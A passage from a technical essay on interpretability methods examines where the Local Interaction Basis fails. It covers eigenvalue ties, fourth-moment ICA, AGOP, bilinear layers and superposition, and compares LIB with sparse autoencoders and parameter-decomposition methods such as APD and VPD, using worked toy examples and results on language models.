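Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), each on a quarter of the inputs, and the next and final layer computes $y_1 = f_1^3$ and $y_2 = f_2^3$. There are only two features in two dimensions, so the problem here isn't caused by having more features than dimensions.

Both neurons have variance ½ and their product is always zero, so $G = \tfrac12 I$ and whitening multiplies each neuron by $\sqrt2$. The derivative of $y_1$ with respect to the first whitened coordinate is $3f_1^2/\sqrt2$. The Jacobian is therefore

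$$\begin{pmatrix} 3/\sqrt2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3/\sqrt2 \end{pmatrix},$$

depending on which neuron is active, and averaging $J^TJ$ gives

$$M = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 9/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 9/2 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac94\, I.$$

Every vector is an eigenvector of this matrix, so the rotation LIB returns is arbitrary. But some rotations are better than others, because each output depends on only one feature if the features are $f_1$ and $f_2$, but on both if they are $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$.

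Exact ties like this should be rare in real networks, but near-ties cause the same trouble. If we add $0.01f_2$ to $y_1$ and $0.01f_1$ to $y_2$, the eigenvalues of $M$ become about 2.265 and 2.235, and the eigenvectors lie exactly along (1, 1) and (1, −1). This negligible interaction turns the axes by 45 degrees, and more data wouldn't turn them back. Sampling error can do the same whenever it is as large as the gap between the eigenvalues. For statistical models with a few hidden factors, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) proves a bound on the error in recovering the rotation from eigenvalues, and this bound is inversely proportional to the gap.

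Some ties are harmless, such as those between features of the same frequency in modular addition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect up to two pure features for each frequency, which differ only in phase. If a sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal influence, any rotation of the two gives another pair of sinusoids with that frequency. Only ties between different frequencies would produce mixed features, so modular addition is an easy test. In GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues found that LIB and PCA directions looked much the same, and that the second rotation did not seem to make the directions more interpretable. Near-ties could explain this, but so could the failure of several of LIB's other assumptions.

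The pairing of derivatives with activations also matters. Suppose we replace the cubes with $y_1 = 3f_1f_2^2$ and $y_2 = 3f_1^2f_2$. On the data, this layer has the same two Jacobians as before, but they are swapped, so the derivative with respect to $f_1$ is now nonzero only when $f_1$ is zero. $G$ and $M$ don't change, so LIB again gives both directions an influence of 9/4. But the two layers have different outputs. The cubes copy the activations, because $1^3 = 1$ and $(-1)^3 = -1$, while the new outputs are zero on every input in the data.

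### What fourth moments add

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard way to choose the rotation that whitening leaves open. It assumes that the data are linear mixtures of statistically independent quantities, and it looks for the rotation that undoes the mixing. Many versions use the fourth moment, which is the average fourth power of a coordinate. For a normal distribution with variance 1 it is 3, and mixing independent quantities brings it closer to 3. If two independent coordinates have variance 1 and fourth moment $\kappa$, the fourth moment at an angle $\theta$ between them is

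$$3 + (\kappa - 3)\left(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta\right).$$

The second bracket is 1 along the axes and ½ halfway between them.

Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent and that each is 1 or −1 on 10 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise. With the cubes as the next layer, $M$ is $0.09\,I$, so LIB still doesn't single out a basis. But after whitening, the fourth moment is 10 along each axis and 6.5 halfway between them, and ICA recovers $f_1$ and $f_2$ up to sign and order. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* proves that this works, again with hidden factors, when the factors are independent, have the same distribution and have a fourth moment above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Features like these meet the last condition if each is active on less than a third of inputs. At exactly a third, the fourth moment is 3 in every direction, and one would need the sixth moment.

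ICA gives a different answer for the original four points. Their fourth moment is 2 along the axes and 1 halfway between, so a method that looks for values far from 3 picks $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. This is correct by the standard of independence, because each is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, whereas $f_1$ and $f_2$ are dependent because exactly one is active at a time. Choosing the *largest* fourth moment, which favours coordinates that are usually zero, would give $f_1$ and $f_2$ instead.

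No rule that uses only the activations can be right every time. After whitening, the two-neuron layer from the first section has exactly the same four points, and there the features $p$ and $q$ do lie halfway between the axes. What differs is the next layer, and its derivatives settle the question if one keeps them separate for each input. For a unit step along $\mathbf v$ in whitened coordinates, the squared response $\lVert J\mathbf v\rVert^2$ of the cubes is:

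| Direction | When $f_1$ is active | When $f_2$ is active | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along $f_1$ | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 10.1 |
| Halfway between | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.1 |

$M$ contains only the means, which are equal. The mean square is largest along the two axes, so it identifies the features that LIB misses.

### Strong effects on a few inputs

The same averaging affects which directions LIB keeps. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent whitened coordinates with normal distributions. The next layer computes $y_2 = b$ on every input. It computes $y_1 = 10a$ on 1 percent of inputs, when some third coordinate acts as a switch, and $y_1 = 0$ on the rest. The influences are

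$$\lambda_a = 0.01 \times 10^2 = 1, \qquad \lambda_b = 1^2 = 1.$$

Fixing either coordinate at zero adds 1 to the mean squared error. Whether that matters depends on how large an error the rest of the network can tolerate:

| Errors that matter | Inputs affected by dropping $a$ | Inputs affected by dropping $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 0.5 | 0.96% | 62% |
| Larger than 3 | 0.76% | 0.27% |

Which of the two is far more important depends on the size of error that matters: it is $b$ if small errors matter and $a$ if only large errors do. Both have an influence of 1, and because of this tie LIB could also combine them into two mixed features that each matter a little on most inputs and a lot on a few.

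Merullo and colleagues suspected that this kind of averaging was why their edited model got worse at mathematics and factual recall. Decomposing the gradients of individual inputs, as Chrisman and colleagues do, would distinguish the two cases, because $a$ has a few large gradients and $b$ has many small ones.

### The case for second moments

For a layer with 768 dimensions, the symmetric matrix of second moments has 295,296 distinct entries, while a table of all fourth moments would have about 14.6 billion. ICA doesn't need the whole table, since it can evaluate one direction at a time, but it needs more data than a method that uses only second moments. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025), which recovers rotations from higher moments, bounds the sampling error for data without heavy tails. For fourth moments in $n$ dimensions and $N$ samples, the bound includes a term proportional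 to $n^2/N$. In GPT2-small, $n^2$ is about 590,000, more than the number of tokens from which LIB estimated $M$. Rare features also produce heavy tails, so estimating their fourth moments would probably take still more data.

LIB's independence from the network's coordinates is no advantage over ICA, because the directions with extreme fourth moments rotate along with the whitened activations.

The strongest support comes from the theorem on deep linear networks, but in those networks the Jacobian is the same on every input, so averaging it loses nothing. In nonlinear networks, the error bound for Gaussian activations still supports using second moments to choose which directions to keep. Second moments are less reliable for rotating those directions, so one could use LIB to choose the directions and use higher moments only to rotate those with nearly equal influence.

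### What averaged Jacobians capture in trained networks

Researchers outside interpretability have tested matrices like $M$ on many more networks. One such matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^T$ over the data, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of a network's output with respect to a layer's input. For a network with several outputs, the AGOP is the average of $J^TJ$, which is the Jacobian Gram matrix of the global interaction basis in neuron coordinates.

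Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues conjectured in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) that training makes $W^TW$ proportional to the AGOP, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. In the first layers of networks trained on four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998. For networks trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule, which makes the AGOP equal to $W^TKW$. This is proportional to $W^TW$ whenever $K$ is a multiple of the identity.

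Radhakrishnan and colleagues' lipstick experiment is better evidence that the AGOP reflects what a network uses. A network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8 percent accuracy, but the diagonal entries of both matrices indicated that it relied on the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percent when they replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, but by 27.2 percent when they replaced the eyes.

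This shows that the AGOP can find *where* the relevant information is, but not that its eigenvectors are features. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of the conjecture for deep linear networks and then gave a counterexample with two ReLUs. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the inputs fall equally often in each quadrant. The weight matrix of the hidden layer is the identity, but

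$$\text{AGOP} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. The eigenvalues differ, but both eigenvectors still mix the two inputs that the network processes separately. If the inputs are uniform on a square, whitening changes only their scale, so LIB would also mix them.

The individual gradients are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the two separate units are easy to see in them. Their mean is (½, ½), and subtracting it before averaging the products would leave $\tfrac14 I$. The eigenvectors therefore come entirely from the mean gradient, which does not show how the two units differ.

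Tansley and colleagues also show that a third hidden neuron can restore the proportionality. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. $W^TW$ can therefore match the AGOP perfectly even in a network that never uses the shared eigenvectors. The subspace is more reliable. In networks trained on functions of 20 variables that depend on only five directions, the first-layer weights captured the five-dimensional structure, and did so more accurately with more data.

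The AGOP's practical successes also depend mostly on subspaces. A recursive feature machine fits a predictor based on similarities between data points, computes its AGOP, rescales the inputs accordingly and repeats. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists its uses in prediction from tables, optimization, and the monitoring and steering of AI models. The usual similarity measures depend on distances, so rotating the rescaled inputs makes no difference. The method can therefore predict well even if none of the AGOP's eigenvectors is a meaningful feature.

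*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) does use the eigenvectors themselves, as "concept vectors" for steering. But its AGOPs each come from a predictor with a single output, so the concept is already known. LIB has to separate all of a layer's features at once, with none of them specified in advance.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that keeps the pairing between gradients and activations. Let $\mathbf h$ be the layer's input, $\mathbf p = W\mathbf h$ its preactivations, $\ell$ the loss on one input and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss and the pull of weight decay cancel:

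$$\gamma W + \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_{\mathbf p}\ell)\,\mathbf h^T\right] = 0.$$

Multiplying by $W^T$ from the left and using the chain rule gives

$$W^TW = -\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_{\mathbf h}\ell)\,\mathbf h^T\right].$$

This is still an average of products, but each product combines a gradient and an activation from the same input, so shuffling the activations across inputs would change the result. In ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, this average generally correlated with $W^TW$ more strongly than the AGOP did. It also did better than a version of the AGOP that uses loss gradients without the activations, which suggests that the pairing matters. A close match is expected, though, because the equation must hold at convergence. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which the AGOP is nearly uncorrelated with $W^TW$.

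The difference hardly affected prediction. Across 120 tabular datasets, recursive feature machines averaged 85.2 percent accuracy with the paired matrix and 85.1 percent with the AGOP, compared with 83.7 percent for the same kind of predictor without feature learning. Averaged derivatives seem to be good enough for deciding how much weight to give each part of the input, but LIB relies on them for more than that.

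### Exact interactions in bilinear layers

For one kind of layer, it is possible to keep all the interactions instead of averaging them. A bilinear layer passes its input through two weight matrices and multiplies the results entry by entry, with no other activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the fact that, apart from biases, each output of such a layer has the form

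$$y = \mathbf x^T Q\,\mathbf x,$$

where the symmetric matrix $Q$ contains the strength of every pairwise interaction between inputs. One can compute $Q$ from the weights without any data. Its eigenvectors split the output into a sum of squares, each multiplied by an eigenvalue, with no interactions left between them.

Comparing $Q$ with $M$ shows how much averaging removes. The gradient of $y$ is $2Q\mathbf x$, so for centred and whitened inputs

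$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[4Q\,\mathbf x\mathbf x^TQ\right] = 4Q^2.$$

Squaring $Q$ removes the signs of its eigenvalues. The outputs $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ both give $M = I$, although the first involves an interaction between the inputs and the second doesn't. The two matrices $Q$ are different:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

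Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy of handwritten digit classifiers. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. They also trained a bilinear network on a task from an interpretability challenge. In this task, the correct label depends on how closely an image resembles a hidden target image or its negative. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity.

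Exact interactions don't fully determine the features either. For $x_1x_2$, the eigenvectors of $Q$ are along $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If the network represents $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and multiplies them, the eigenvectors mix the two features, just as LIB can. Each output also has its own $Q$ and its own eigenvectors, whereas LIB needs a single basis for the whole layer. When no output features are known in advance, Pearce and colleagues suggest a higher-order SVD. LIB's stacking of Jacobians also comes from higher-order SVD, but Pearce and colleagues apply it to the complete table of interactions.

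The method doesn't work on the ReLU and GELU layers that LIB was designed for. Using it would require training a new model with bilinear layers, which perform almost as well in language modelling as layers with current activation functions. In their language-model experiments, Pearce and colleagues used $Q$ to study how features interact, but took the features themselves from learned dictionaries.

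## The assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions

A change of basis gives a layer as many coordinates as it has dimensions, and LIB can only reduce that number. If a layer has more features than dimensions, no change of basis can give each feature its own coordinate, whichever statistics are used to compute the basis.

### Three features in a plane

Superposition can work when few features are active at once. The smallest case has three features in two dimensions. Suppose that exactly one feature is active on each input, all three are equally common, and the activation vector $\mathbf f$ is one of

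$$\mathbf u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

These vectors point 120 degrees apart. The next and final layer has one neuron per feature, $y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf u_i\cdot\mathbf f)$. When feature 1 is active, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLUs set the negative ones to zero, giving outputs of (1, 0, 0), so each neuron responds only to its own feature.

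If features 1 and 2 were active together, their vectors would add and the outputs would be (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). With all three active, the vectors would cancel and every output would be zero. Superposition therefore needs features that are rarely active. Such interference is less of a problem in larger layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as Chrisman and colleagues note.

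The three vectors have mean zero, so the activation Gram matrix is

$$G = \tfrac13\left(\mathbf u_1\mathbf u_1^T + \mathbf u_2\mathbf u_2^T + \mathbf u_3\mathbf u_3^T\right) = \tfrac12 I.$$

Whitening multiplies the activations by $\sqrt2$ and so divides the derivatives by $\sqrt2$. When feature $i$ is active, the only nonzero row of the Jacobian is $\mathbf u_i^T/\sqrt2$. Averaging over the three cases gives

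$$M = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\left(\mathbf u_1\mathbf u_1^T + \mathbf u_2\mathbf u_2^T + \mathbf u_3\mathbf u_3^T\right) = \tfrac14 I.$$

LIB returns two features with influence ¼ each, along arbitrary perpendicular axes. The same kind of tie occurred with two features in two dimensions, but per-input derivatives could identify the right axes in that case. The right directions are also easy to find here, because after whitening, the average cube of the coordinate at angle $\theta$ is $0.71\cos 3\theta$, which is largest at exactly 0, 120 and 240 degrees. However, a basis of a plane can include only two of these three directions.

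No basis can isolate even one of the features. A coordinate that responds only to feature 1 would have to be zero on both $\mathbf u_2$ and $\mathbf u_3$, but these vectors span the plane, so the coordinate would be zero everywhere. On the original axes, for instance, the first coordinate is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for the other two. The second is 0 for feature 1, 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3.

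These axes also make the interactions less sparse. $y_1$ depends on one coordinate and the other two outputs each depend on both, which makes five connections. Non-perpendicular axes, with $\mathbf u_1\cdot\mathbf f$ and $\mathbf u_2\cdot\mathbf f$ as the coordinates, can reduce this to four. Reducing it to three requires three coordinates and a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to remove the interference between them.

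### Why start from a basis?

Bushnaq and colleagues started from a basis because it is simpler and because they wanted an approach independent of the rest of the field's. Most of the field was working on sparse dictionary learning, which assumes superposition. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary.

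A practical advantage of a basis is that the dimension of the layer limits the number of features. Whoever trains an SAE has to choose the size of the dictionary, and the features depend on that choice. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) discusses this problem, known as feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary tends to contain more specific features that are active less often. Even if a layer only applies a simple linear map, a larger dictionary can keep dividing its inputs more finely, so the description of the layer grows although the layer hasn't changed.

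The two hypotheses could also each be true of part of the same layer. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that activation space might split into subspaces, some containing more sparse features than dimensions and others containing denser features in an ordinary basis. LIB might then work on part of the layer.

### What LIB found in language models

The main test on language models was the same edge deletion as on the toy models, with a different criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues removed as many edges as they could while keeping the model's cross-entropy loss within 0.1 of the original. They call this threshold arbitrary and the increase relatively large. (It multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11.)

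In GPT2-small, 80 to 95 percent of the edges could be removed in both the LIB and PCA bases. LIB did slightly better overall, mostly in MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. Apollo Research's summary, however, reports no increase in sparsity over PCA for GPT2-small and only a slight one for TinyStories-1M. In that smaller model, though, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer.

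With 768 features on each side of a layer, there are 589,824 possible edges between them. Removing 80 to 95 percent of these still leaves about 29,000 to 118,000 edges, compared with a few dozen to a few hundred in the toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the resulting graph, apart from the influence of token position, and found no modules in it.

Token position also accounts for the features that could be interpreted. In the middle of GPT2-small, it explains about 97 percent of the variance of the first four LIB features. One marks the first token, one increases steadily along the text, and two vary sinusoidally with position. PCA finds very similar features.

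The other features they examined were hard to interpret. Feature 109, a typical example, has its highest values mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with some surnames that begin with H, and its lowest mostly on the token "cos". Neither pattern accounts for the texts with values in between. Three more features that Bushnaq and colleagues picked at random were no clearer. One had its most negative values on words related to watching, but the pattern didn't hold elsewhere.

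### Was superposition to blame?

Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that LIB failed on language models because these models don't represent features in a basis of this kind. A LessWrong commenter on Apollo Research's summary made the same guess, writing that "sparse, overcomplete representations really are a thing". The summary cites the progress of dictionary learning, and Bushnaq and colleagues report a subjective impression that SAE features were easier to interpret than LIB's.

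Some of the results fit this explanation well. Every token has a position, so positional features are always active and are poor candidates for superposition. If GPT2-small stores these in ordinary dimensions and superposes rarer features in the rest, LIB should find the positional ones and little else, which is roughly what happened. Feature 109 also looks like a mixture. In the three-feature example, a coordinate can be 1 for one feature and −½ for two others, so only its highest values seem to have a clear meaning.

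But a badly chosen rotation would produce the same observations as too many features. If GPT2-small had exactly 768 features and LIB rotated them wrongly, each coordinate would still mix several of them. PCA would also still find the positional features if they had a large variance. So we can't tell from these observations whether the cause is too many features or instead near-ties in influence, saturated attention or too little data.

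Comparing the two language models doesn't settle the matter either, because they differ in several ways at once:

| | GPT2-small | TinyStories-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 85 million | 1 million |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 64 |
| Tokens used for $M$ | 512,000 | 10 million |
| Tokens per distinct entry of $M$ | 1.7 | 4,800 |
| LIB needs fewer edges than PCA in | some early attention layers and most MLP layers | all attention and MLP layers |

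The difference in data is very large, because $M$ also has far fewer distinct entries to estimate in the smaller model (2,080 instead of 295,296). The last row of the table would therefore make sense even if both models had the same amount of superposition. It isn't clear which model should have more superposition, since TinyStories-1M has far fewer dimensions, but simple children's stories may require fewer features. Even with the extra data, LIB's advantage on TinyStories-1M was modest, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain everything.

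The success of SAEs is weaker support than it seems, because high interpretability scores don't prove that the network computes with the SAE's features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* cites an experiment by Heap and others in which SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights received about the same automated interpretability scores as SAEs trained on the real model. A random network hasn't learned any features, so an SAE can evidently find interpretable patterns in the text itself.

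The existing alternatives to LIB change several things at once, which makes their results harder to interpret. A cleaner test would be to learn two dictionaries with the same method, one with as many entries as the layer has dimensions and one with many more, and compare how sparsely their features interact. If the small dictionary's features interacted nearly as sparsely as the large one's, the basis assumption would not be the main problem.

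### Dictionaries with sparse Jacobians

The paired dictionaries that Lucy Farnik and three others train on an MLP layer in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* come closest to LIB's original aim. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, each dictionary has 64 entries per dimension, of which only $k = 32$ are active on any token. Training minimizes

$$\lVert\mathbf x - \hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf y - \hat{\mathbf y}\rVert^2 + \frac{c}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert,$$

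up to constant factors, where $\hat{\mathbf x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf y}$ are the dictionaries' reconstructions of the layer's input and output, $J$ is the Jacobian between the two sets of features, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because the penalty sums absolute values, rotating the features can change it, unlike LIB's sum of squared derivatives. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have squares that add up to about 1, but their absolute values add up to 1 and about 1.41, so the penalty favours the row with a single connection. The penalty applies to each token's Jacobian separately, before any averaging.

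The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute, with about a trillion entries for 32,000 features on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens. But for each token, only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries matter, and they can be computed with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of dictionaries on a small Pythia model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

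At a suitable penalty strength, the Jacobians became sparser while the reconstructions stayed nearly as good and the features about as interpretable. Farnik and her coauthors then repeated the experiment on models with random weights. The trained models had sparser Jacobians than the random ones, and the penalty widened the gap. This is better evidence than interpretability scores, because the sparsity depends at least partly on something the network has learned.

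They also tested LIB's assumption that derivatives predict the effects of larger changes. They lowered an active input feature by 1 (the median value was 2.5) and measured the effect on an output feature. In 97.7 percent of pairs, the size of the change was almost exactly what the derivative predicted. Most of the exceptions had a derivative near zero but a large change, usually because the step crossed a threshold. Linearization therefore seems a reasonable approximation for an MLP layer in these coordinates. The experiment doesn't cover attention, where saturation is more of a concern.

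The results show that sparse interactions are possible in real language models if one allows enough features. The main comparisons are between large dictionaries trained with and without the penalty, so they don't show that LIB was limited by its use of a basis. The method also handles only one MLP layer at a time, whereas LIB describes the whole network.

### Splitting up the weights

In the conclusion of the LIB paper, Bushnaq and colleagues said they were interested in extending LIB to overcomplete bases. Several of them instead developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits up the network's weights and doesn't require choosing coordinates for the activations. Braun and colleagues describe a trained network as a sum of *parameter components*, each a vector with as many entries as the network has weights. APD trains the components to add up to the original weights,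 to be as simple as possible (roughly, low rank), and to be needed on as few inputs as possible.

The three-feature layer shows how this avoids the limit on the number of features. Suppose that a previous layer holds the three features separately. The weights that write them into the plane are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

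A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into at most two pieces, because its rank is 2. But each column is used only when its own feature is active, so the natural description has three pieces, each with one column of the matrix and zeros elsewhere.

This also resolves another reader's worry in the LessWrong discussion about how weights with many unused directions fit with activations that have more features than dimensions. The matrix $W$ has six entries, so three components fit easily within the six-dimensional space of such matrices. But they write to three directions in a plane, where they are overcomplete.

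Braun and colleagues tested APD on this type of network, a toy model of superposition that Elhage and others introduced in 2022. The average cosine similarity between the network's true columns and the matching components was 0.998 with 5 features in 2 dimensions, and 0.996 with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components were only 89 and 94 percent of the correct length, respectively, and the smaller network needed a special adjustment to work. In another toy model, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues spread the neurons over two layers, more of the components handled two functions.

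APD keeps parts of LIB's approach. It decides which components an input needs by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on the output. Braun and colleagues expect the resulting components to ignore the two kinds of direction that LIB drops, those with no activations and those with no effect downstream. They also suggest that LIB's random-sign shortcut could reduce the number of backward passes. They acknowledge that APD's gradients, like LIB's, become unreliable when a softmax saturates. APD also has to store many components that are each as large as the network, which is impractical beyond toy models.

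Chrisman and colleagues stay closer to the loss geometry behind LIB. For each input, they pick another input at random and compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the two outputs. They then learn a set of weight directions, a few of which can be combined to reconstruct any such gradient. Besides the five-feature network mentioned earlier, they tested a network in which different computations share the same weights. The reconstruction error there was 6.4 percent, and the directions recovered the network's learned coefficients with an $r^2$ of 0.92. On a network that squares its inputs, the error was 32 percent, probably in part because they set the number of directions to use too low.

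Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of TinyStories-8M into 100 directions. Many of these had a recognizable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or "a" after "Once upon". But the reconstruction error was 40 percent, and they present the experiment as a preliminary demonstration with little tuning.

In the toy models, we can count more features than dimensions. Success on these models confirms that dropping the basis assumption helps when superposition is present, which already follows from the three-feature example. It can't show how much superposition GPT2-small has.

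### A whole language model

APD's successors made the approach practical for larger networks, partly by no longer using gradients to measure importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that takes less compute than APD, is less sensitive to its settings, and no longer shrinks the components. The method divides each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents* and trains a separate network to predict which of them are needed for a given input. It checks these predictions by reducing the supposedly unneeded subcomponents by random amounts and measuring the effect on the output.

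Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that random reductions can miss combinations that do a lot of damage. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging combinations. It adds a penalty on subcomponents that are needed often, because a single rank-one matrix can sometimes combine several unrelated computations.

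They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The model's loss was 2.71, and running it with different subsets of the subcomponents gave:

| What runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 |
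| Only subcomponents with some predicted importance | 2.94 |

The increase of 0.23 in the last row is more than twice what the LIB edge test allowed, and the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition is also vulnerable to searches for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to searches of that length.

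Comparing these numbers with LIB's edge counts would be misleading, because VPD can choose different subcomponents for each token, whereas the LIB test deletes the same edges for every input. In the three-feature example, each input uses only one of the three connections, but all three must be kept because each is needed for some input. Similarly, if features are rare, even a perfect description would need many edges to cover the whole dataset. The large number of edges that GPT2-small needed therefore doesn't by itself show that the basis is bad.

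VPD was free to use more subcomponents than dimensions, and the subcomponent counts allow a rough check on whether it did. The model has 24 decomposed matrices, each with a rank of at most 768, so bases would allow up to 24 × 768 = 18,432 rank-one subcomponents. VPD ended up with 9,972, or about 416 per matrix. On average, it stayed well below the limit that was supposed to explain why LIB failed.

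This means that VPD's success can't be explained simply by its having more features than dimensions. Unlike LIB, VPD selects subcomponents separately for each token, tests them by removal instead of by derivatives, and doesn't require perpendicular directions after whitening. Any of these differences could account for part of its advantage. The model may still have superposition, however. Individual matrices may have more than 768 subcomponents, and several matrices read from the same residual stream, so the directions they read could together outnumber its dimensions. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that one subcomponent was doing two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative, in which case the count is too low.
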